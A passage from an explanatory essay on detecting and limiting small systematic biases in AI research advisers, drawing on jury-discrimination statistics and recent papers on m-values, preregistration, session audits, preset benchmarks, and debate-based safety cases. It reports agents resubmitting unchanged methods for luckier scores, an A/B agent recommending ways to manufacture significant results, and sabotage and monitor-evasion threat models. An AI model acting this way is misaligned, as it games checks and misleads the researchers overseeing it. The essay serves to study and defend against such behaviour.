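so the shortfall of 349 people was about 29 standard deviations. The Court put the probability of such a large gap by chance at less than 1 in 10^140. It noted that, in samples of this size, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

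The judges disagreed about whether 79.1% was the right standard. Chief Justice Burger argued in dissent that only people eligible to serve should count. Only 72% of the county's adults had Spanish surnames, and he thought the literacy requirement would disqualify many of them. The majority calculated two alternatives, 76.1% if everyone born abroad was left out and 65% if only people aged 25 or over with some schooling were counted. The table shows the shortfall under each standard.

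| Comparison group | Mexican American share | Expected among 870 | Shortfall over 11 years | Shortfall on Partida's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 79.1% | 688 | 29 standard deviations | 3.2 standard deviations |
| Excluding people born abroad | 76.1% | 662 | 26 | 2.7 |
| Adults | 72% | 626 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Aged 25 or over with some schooling | 65% | 566 | 16 | 1.4 |

The shortfall on Partida's list could be either suspicious or ordinary, depending on the standard. But over 11 years, chance can't explain the shortfall under any of the four standards.

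The bias was also very large, about one standard deviation per name, which is ten times the tilt of the team's AI system. If the commissioners had chosen 74 Mexican Americans in every 100 people, about 5 fewer than random selection would produce, the shortfall over 11 years would have been 3.6 standard deviations. In a single year, with about 79 names, it would have been only 1.1.

Later courts also wanted a long record. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to consider one year's grand jury on its own because the Supreme Court had required evidence over a significant period. Even a long record may show only a small gap. In *Boykins v. Maggio*, a Louisiana case, 79 of 670 potential grand jurors over about seven years were Black. Their share of the population predicted about 93, a difference of only about 1.6 standard deviations.

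The Supreme Court considered the statistics together with evidence that the selection was highly subjective and that the commissioners could recognise Spanish surnames. Combined, these facts established a prima facie case of deliberate discrimination, which is enough to win unless the other side rebuts it. The State then had to explain the gap, but it called only the judge who had appointed the commissioners, not the commissioners themselves. The Court ruled five to four for Partida.

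Justice Powell's dissent accepted that the gap was not due to chance but argued that neutral causes were more likely than discrimination, partly because three of the five commissioners were Mexican American. This objection would matter less for AI advice, because a bias causes drift whether or not anyone intends it.

### What would an unbiased AI adviser say?

A research team can keep much better records than anyone had on Shipman. It can save every question and answer from the first day, along with the alternatives the AI system considered. But it usually lacks an agreed figure for what an unbiased adviser would have said.

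Like auditors, the team could ask an independent researcher to answer the same questions. But detecting a small bias takes hundreds of answers, which is far more work than checking ten estimates. Later events could settle some narrow questions, such as whether a bug caused an odd result, but not questions about experiments the team never ran.

Or it could compare the AI system with other advisers, as the statisticians compared Shipman with other doctors. Those comparisons worked because the other doctors were not murdering their patients. AI models may all share a bias, as the three forecasting models did, and a comparison would then reveal only a model that was unusually biased.

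The nearest equivalent of a county's population is the full set of acceptable answers. Miao and colleagues approximated such a set for the immigration question by collecting thousands of statistical models. Nobody can list every reasonable next experiment this way, and the result would depend on how people counted the experiments. If the list contained ten versions of a short test and one long test, random selection would recommend a short test about ten times out of eleven.

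The right figure may also depend on whether the training method works, which is what the team is trying to find out. If it does, an unbiased adviser should give the kinder reply more often. The reviewer would need to know how well the method works before she could say whether 55% was too high. The medical statisticians had a similar problem with doctors whose patients were unusually ill, but they could look for outside evidence, such as the number of deaths in care homes.

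An error in the reviewer's standard affects a test in the same way as a bias in the adviser. Suppose an unbiased adviser would give the kinder reply 50% of the time, but the reviewer believes the rate is 53%. She would expect 212 kinder replies in 400, so the biased adviser's 220 would be only 0.8 standard deviations too high, and she would probably conclude that it was fair. If she believed the rate was 47%, a fair adviser would look slightly biased after 400 answers. After 10,000 it would be six standard deviations from her expectation, so more data would make her more confident in the wrong conclusion.

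In Hidalgo County, the rival standards differed by 14 percentage points, but the gap measured against the whole population was 40 points, so the bias was obvious under any of them. The team's AI system leans by only 5 points, so even a 3-point error in the standard could hide most of the bias. These older practices are therefore a good model for finding large biases in AI advice, but they can find small ones only on questions where the team has a very accurate standard or can compare the adviser's answers with each other, as counterfactual pairs do.

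### Who would investigate an alarm?

An alarm about an AI adviser would need an investigation too, since the adviser might have favoured the method because it works. In Hidalgo County, the commissioners could have explained how they chose the names, although the Supreme Court noted that simply denying any racial motive would not have been enough. An AI system's explanation is even weaker evidence, because models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. The team would have to rely mostly on its own records and further tests.

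It would also be investigating its own work, and may want the method to succeed. Companies have outside auditors, public inquiries obtained the medical records, and Partida could use the county's jury lists against it. An AI company's research logs are usually private, and no outsider has a comparable right to see them. An outsider would also need records from many projects to distinguish a lasting bias from errors shared within a single project, just as the Imperial researchers needed data from many doctors.

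## What can a research program do to find or limit the drift?

A research team can look for bias in the answers it has received, leave the AI system fewer choices, or retrain the system to remove the bias. The team has to decide how much drift it can accept before it can judge whether any of these is good enough.

### Setting a drift budget

Suppose the team decides to tolerate a drift of 20σ, or 2 points, over its 400 questions, which is as large as the noise from an unbiased adviser. Dividing this drift budget by 400 gives a permitted tilt of 0.05σ per answer, or at most 52.5 kinder replies in every 100. The table shows what different budgets imply. Its last column gives the number of answers a pooled test needs to detect the permitted tilt.

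| Drift budget | Permitted tilt | Kinder replies per 100 | Chance of adopting a useless method | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10σ (1 point) | 0.025σ | 51.25 | 17% | about 9,900 |
| 20σ (2 points) | 0.05σ | 52.5 | 33% | about 2,470 |
| 40σ (4 points) | 0.1σ | 55 | 71% | 618 |

Even the 20σ budget is loose, because a useless method would pass a third of the time with an adviser at that limit, compared with about 7% with an unbiased one. But no reviewer could enforce the budget by checking answers one at a time. At the usual cutoff of 1.645σ, she would flag 5.5% of the answers from the adviser at the limit and 5% of those from the unbiased one.

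The team can also stay within its budget by letting the AI system decide fewer questions. With a tilt of 0.1σ, people would have to settle half of the 400 questions. This works whichever way the system leans, but it takes up researchers' time. It also assumes that the researchers share no bias, which is doubtful if language models learned some of their biases from people.

### Logs, pairs and withheld results

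The easiest precaution is to keep a complete log of the prompts, the answers, the rejected alternatives and what the team did next. Without one, nobody can run a pooled test later or find the decisions to revisit after an alarm. But a log doesn't provide an unbiased standard to judge the answers against.

Counterfactual pairs supply part of the missing standard. The team can mix them in with ordinary questions, so that the AI system is less likely to recognise a test and behave differently. Detecting a tilt of 0.05σ would take about 240 pairs, twice as many as a tilt of 0.1σ. That is 480 extra questions, more than the project itself contains. The method's weakness is that the team has to guess which details to change.

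The team can also test its AI on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, giving an agent the notes, documents and code from partway through, and comparing its work with what people did. They also suggest using older models, since more results are new to them, though an older model's biases may differ from the current one's. Another option is tasks that a specialist can mark reliably but a non-specialist can't.

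To measure tilt this way, the team could ask the AI system to predict the withheld results and check whether its errors lean in one direction. The test would need to include failed and unpublished projects, because published results alone can be misleading. Suppose 40 of every 100 methods researchers try work, but 70 of every 100 they publish do. A system that expected 55 in 100 to work would look pessimistic when tested on published results, although it was too optimistic about research as a whole. Few teams have hundreds of failed and unpublished projects to test on.

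A team could test its own checks by planting a bias. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one group prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another group tries to find them. One researcher could adapt this by secretly changing 20 stricter replies to kinder ones in a log from a balanced adviser. If the others can't find the bias, they have little reason to trust their checks when they find no bias in the real log.

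### The m-value

When a question is about how to analyse existing data, AI agents can generate the range of acceptable analyses. Miao and colleagues use such a range to calculate the m-value of a reported result. A p-value measures how often a fixed analysis would give a result this extreme with new data if there were no real effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and measures how often a different acceptable analysis would give a result at least as extreme:

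m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results at or below the reported one) and (share with results at or above it)

If 100 of 4,392 acceptable analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the share would be 2.3%. Doubling that share, to allow for extreme results in either direction, gives an m-value of about 0.05.

Miao and colleagues generate the analyses with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap, which collects every acceptable model that the agents tried, not only the ones they reported. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced over 6,000 models, and the 4,392 that passed review became the reference. The runs cost about $1.68 each, or about $100 in total, and the same reference can be used for any reported result on the same question and data.

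Across the collection, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the limited sample of survey respondents did. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range of 0.040, about 2.8 times the average width of a 95% confidence interval from a single analysis (0.014). That range included both strongly significant negative effects and significant positive ones.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. About 121 of the analyses (13.5%) had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 45 (5%) expected if the teams had chosen at random from the agents' collection. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the humans' had an m-value that low, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

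The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, in which people try several analyses and publish the striking one. But people and agents may prefer different kinds of analysis. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never used, which could also put human results at the edges of the agents' range.

### Can AI agents reveal a bias that they share?

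The m-value compares a result with what other agents would have found, so it can miss a bias that all the agents share. Suppose the team asks many AI agents to make the same 400 choices again. If those agents are unbiased, they give the kinder reply about 200 times on average, and the team's count of 220 has an m-value of about 0.05, which would prompt a closer look. If the agents also give the kinder reply 55% of the time, they average 220, and the team's result looks typical. An unbiased analysis with 200 kinder replies would then have an m-value of about 0.05 and look suspicious.

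Miao and colleagues tested whether the reference depends on one company's model by rebuilding it with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. The two sets of m-values for the human analyses had a rank correlation of 0.93, and they agreed on 93% of the analyses that counted as extreme. This is good evidence that the result isn't peculiar to one model. But the agreement could be just as high if both models had the same bias, as the three forecasting models did when they all overestimated the chance of "yes".

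A reference also depends on which options the agents have. The immigration dataset had six measures of immigration, four of stock (immigrants living in a country) and two of flow (new arrivals). An agent that used each measure equally often would use stock two-thirds of the time, and stock mostly gave negative estimates. Some of the negative results, which made up 71% of the collection, may therefore come from the dataset having more stock measures than flow measures. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value has meaning only relative to a stated reference, which changes with the prompts, personas and models.

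Shuffled data, like those Miao and colleagues used to test their personas, could reveal some shared biases. The team could randomly relabel its transcripts as coming from before or after the training, so that no real difference remained, and ask agents to analyse the result. Over many shuffles, unbiased agents would find an average improvement of zero. Agents that kept searching until they found an improvement would find an average above zero, even if they all had the same habit. This test needs no unbiased adviser, but it works only for data the team already has, so it can't show whether the agents are biased when they recommend the next experiment.

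### Fixing the analysis before the model exists

The team can also leave less room for the lean by preregistering its studies, as researchers in many fields do. This means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. Preregistration works less well when a language model does the measuring, for instance by labelling transcripts, because a researcher can privately try many prompts and then preregister the one that gave the best result.

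*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers run their main analysis on a model released after they preregister. They finalise the prompts and settings on current models, then preregister them with rules for which future models qualify. The main analysis uses the first qualifying model released afterwards.

They tested this on two tasks where the claimed effect was false. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, which the researchers presumed people had written. In the other, models chose which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful manipulation if it labelled at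 least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

In the review task, 17 of the 23 manipulations that worked on one model (73.9%) failed on the next. In the diary task, 32 of 44 failed (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, and 6 of the 7 manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on the next one. Preregistering a test and running it on the next model detected real effects about as well as repeating the test on the same model. A researcher who preregistered on a random day would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next model.

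The diary figure is hard to interpret because the 53% threshold is easy to reach by luck. With 100 diaries, a judge that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time. About 24% of valid results on this task in the full table crossed the threshold. Combinations that crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so earlier success gave a researcher almost no advantage. This supports the protocol but also suggests that many of the original "manipulations" were luck. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold deliberately and point out that ordinary statistical significance would have required 59%.

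The protocol would stop the team from adjusting its scoring prompt until the training method looked good, but it wouldn't remove a bias that successive models share. It also covers a single planned analysis, and many of the team's questions arise only after an earlier experiment has finished.

Preregistration would also replace many small choices with one large one. Suppose 100 of the 400 questions are about how to score ambiguous transcripts. Using one fixed rule for all of them would move the result by 10 points in one direction or the other, far more than the drift the team was worried about. But a choice that large is easy to notice, so several people can discuss the rule, and the team can report the result with the transcripts scored both ways.

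### Auditing whole sessions

For questions the team can't settle in advance, someone can review the complete record of how a person and an AI system worked together. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes such audits at Meta, where staff use an AI agent to help run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. The agent decides which procedures to run, but ordinary software calculates every number in its reports.

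Even when its numbers were correct, the agent gave biased advice in a number of sessions, recommending ways to reach a positive result, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. Staff sometimes encouraged this. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the new version had a significant effect. A four-week test contains 22 such periods, and each is another chance to find an effect that isn't there. An analyst used to need hours to search them all, but the agent can do it in seconds.

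Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for three warning signs: searching across measures or time periods for a significant result, excluding data after seeing the results, and extending a running experiment after someone has looked at its results. Staff may explore the data freely when looking for a fault, but a decision to launch should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration they fixed before the test began.

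An audit of a whole session can reveal bias that a review of the final report would miss, because the report shows one time period and the session shows the other 21. However, Daley and colleagues do not report how many cases the audits catch. The warning signs also describe an active search for a good result, and the AI system in the team's example never searches. It answers each question once, with a reply that a competent reviewer would approve, so this kind of audit would probably pass it.

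The agent's report template may be more useful against this kind of bias. The software won't produce a report if a required section is empty or a table doesn't come from a recorded analysis. Reports therefore all have the same structure, which makes omissions easier to notice. A research team could require every summary to include the number of ambiguous transcripts and the result under a stricter scoring rule.

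### Preset benchmarks

Another way to limit choice is to fix the tests before the research starts and use them to decide which methods work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe such a system, which they developed at Anthropic, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, in smaller models, so their work closely resembles the imagined team's.

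In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before it had any results. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper and didn't use test data. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

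(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap that a method closes on each benchmark. A method that closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing well only on the tests that suit its method. The researchers also kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether the improvement was general. For all ten behaviours, the best method beat the untrained model on this hidden test.

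The monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. If scores vary randomly between attempts, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. Choosing the best attempt biases the result even though no single attempt is wrong. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues note that choosing the best of roughly 150 honest methods also exaggerates that method's score.

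Fixed benchmarks remove many of the judgements that an AI adviser could bias, but a person still has to choose or build them. If the people who chose the deception benchmarks preferred short conversations, as in the team's older test set, that would affect every method's score. Using several benchmarks from different sources helps, because the agents' methods didn't generalise when they optimised for only one. But an agent can't reduce a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has a benchmark for, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

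Benchmarks also don't correct a bias in which methods the agents try. For sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), 98% of the proposed methods relied on the same basic approach, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. The agents seemed to follow the dominant literature on each problem. If a better approach lay elsewhere, the benchmarks would never test it. The monitor also ran on the same Claude model as the agents, so it may have missed faults they share.

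### Retraining on feedback

A company that develops its own AI system could try to train the bias out. This might work in what Paul Christiano called in 2021 the low-stakes setting, where no small group of decisions can do much harm, so only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. If the system starts to make mistakes, people collect feedback on them and retrain it before the damage becomes serious.

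Christiano gives a limit on the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system. Suppose the system makes T decisions, each decision can cost at most d, and the company needs k decisions' worth of time before it can retrain on new feedback. (Christiano writes ρ for the cost here called d.) The total loss is then at most about

d × k × √T

multiplied by a constant. The square root is the important part. If the number of decisions rises a hundredfold, the limit on the loss rises only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Mathematicians have proved limits like this for simpler learning systems than neural networks, and Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly.

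The result depends on feedback that rewards the better answer on average. Random mistakes in the feedback largely cancel out, but a constant bias does not. If raters slightly overrate kinder replies, the system learns to give too many of them. Further retraining won't correct this, because the system already gets the best possible rating. With the bias in the team's example, the error grows from 4 points after 400 questions to 40 after 4,000, while the √T limit only about triples.

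Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, include such errors in their version of the limit. If training leaves a share w of the answers wrong, the total loss is at most about

d × k × √T + d × w × T

again apart from constant factors. The second part grows in proportion to the number of decisions, just as drift does, and overtakes the first after (k/w)² decisions. If w is 5% and the company can retrain after every decision, that takes 400 decisions. If it can retrain only after every 10, it takes 40,000.

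A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. During training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a judge that imitates human judgement decides which one wins. The argument depends on four claims: that the agent has learned to debate well, that good debating leads to mostly correct answers, that the error rate stays low during use because training continues, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

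To defend the fourth claim, they assume that the agent uses every remaining error to do as much harm as possible, and ask how many bad actions it would need to sabotage a piece of research. The agent works in an isolated data centre for a limited period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. Several debates check the paper, and the company resets the data centre before the next run.

In the team's example, 15 switched replies are enough to create an apparent fall of 3 points. If 1% of the agent's answers were wrong, 400 answers would contain about 4 errors, well below 15. But 1,500 answers would contain about 15, so a long program isn't necessarily safe just because a single run is. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that errors could accumulate across runs that are not isolated from one another. Resetting the agent wouldn't isolate the 400 answers in the example, because they are all used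 to make one decision.

A more basic difficulty is that neither of the team's two possible replies is false. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims would find nothing wrong with the kinder reply. They say "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors" may need other methods. They also suggest debating each action the agent takes, for instance whether it is the right next step. But if competent people disagree about the next step, the judge's own preference decides the debate, and training would then pass any bias in that preference on to the agent.

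Buhl and colleagues propose comparing human judgement with the truth in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but say it is hard to know how much systematic error is acceptable. The drift budget gives one possible figure, a tilt of 0.05σ. Showing that the judges stay below it would take thousands of checkable questions, and their bias on those might differ from their bias on alignment research. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind.

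### Compressing a body of research

The approaches so far mostly leave people with a large number of answers to oversee. To reduce that number, Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent periodically produce a "compactification", a few completely new pieces of research that capture what a large collection of earlier work has found. A second agent then reads only the new pieces and tries to predict the conclusions of the original collection. The compactification gets a higher score when these predictions are better, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

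People could check these few pieces much more carefully than hundreds of papers, and reviewers would have fewer hidden connections between pieces of evidence to miss. This is safer than asking an agent to choose the most important existing papers, because people would then have to trust its judgement of what matters.

The proposed score rewards a compactification for reproducing bias in the original collection. If the team's 400 answers lead to the conclusion that the training reduced deception by 4 points, the best-scoring compactification is one that leads the second agent to predict 4 points, and one that led it to predict the true figure of zero would score worse. Training on this score would therefore produce compactifications that preserve the drift in a shorter and more convincing form.

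People could reduce this risk by doing the new research themselves. The team could condense its project into one experiment that compares new test conversations from the model before and after the training. People would score these by a rule fixed in advance, without knowing which version each came from. With about 1,800 conversations from each version, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 40% to 36%. Because it would not depend on the AI system's scores for earlier transcripts, an apparent fall caused only by biased scoring should disappear. But scoring 3,600 conversations is a lot of work, and if the AI system had recommended which kind of conversation to test, any bias in that recommendation would remain.
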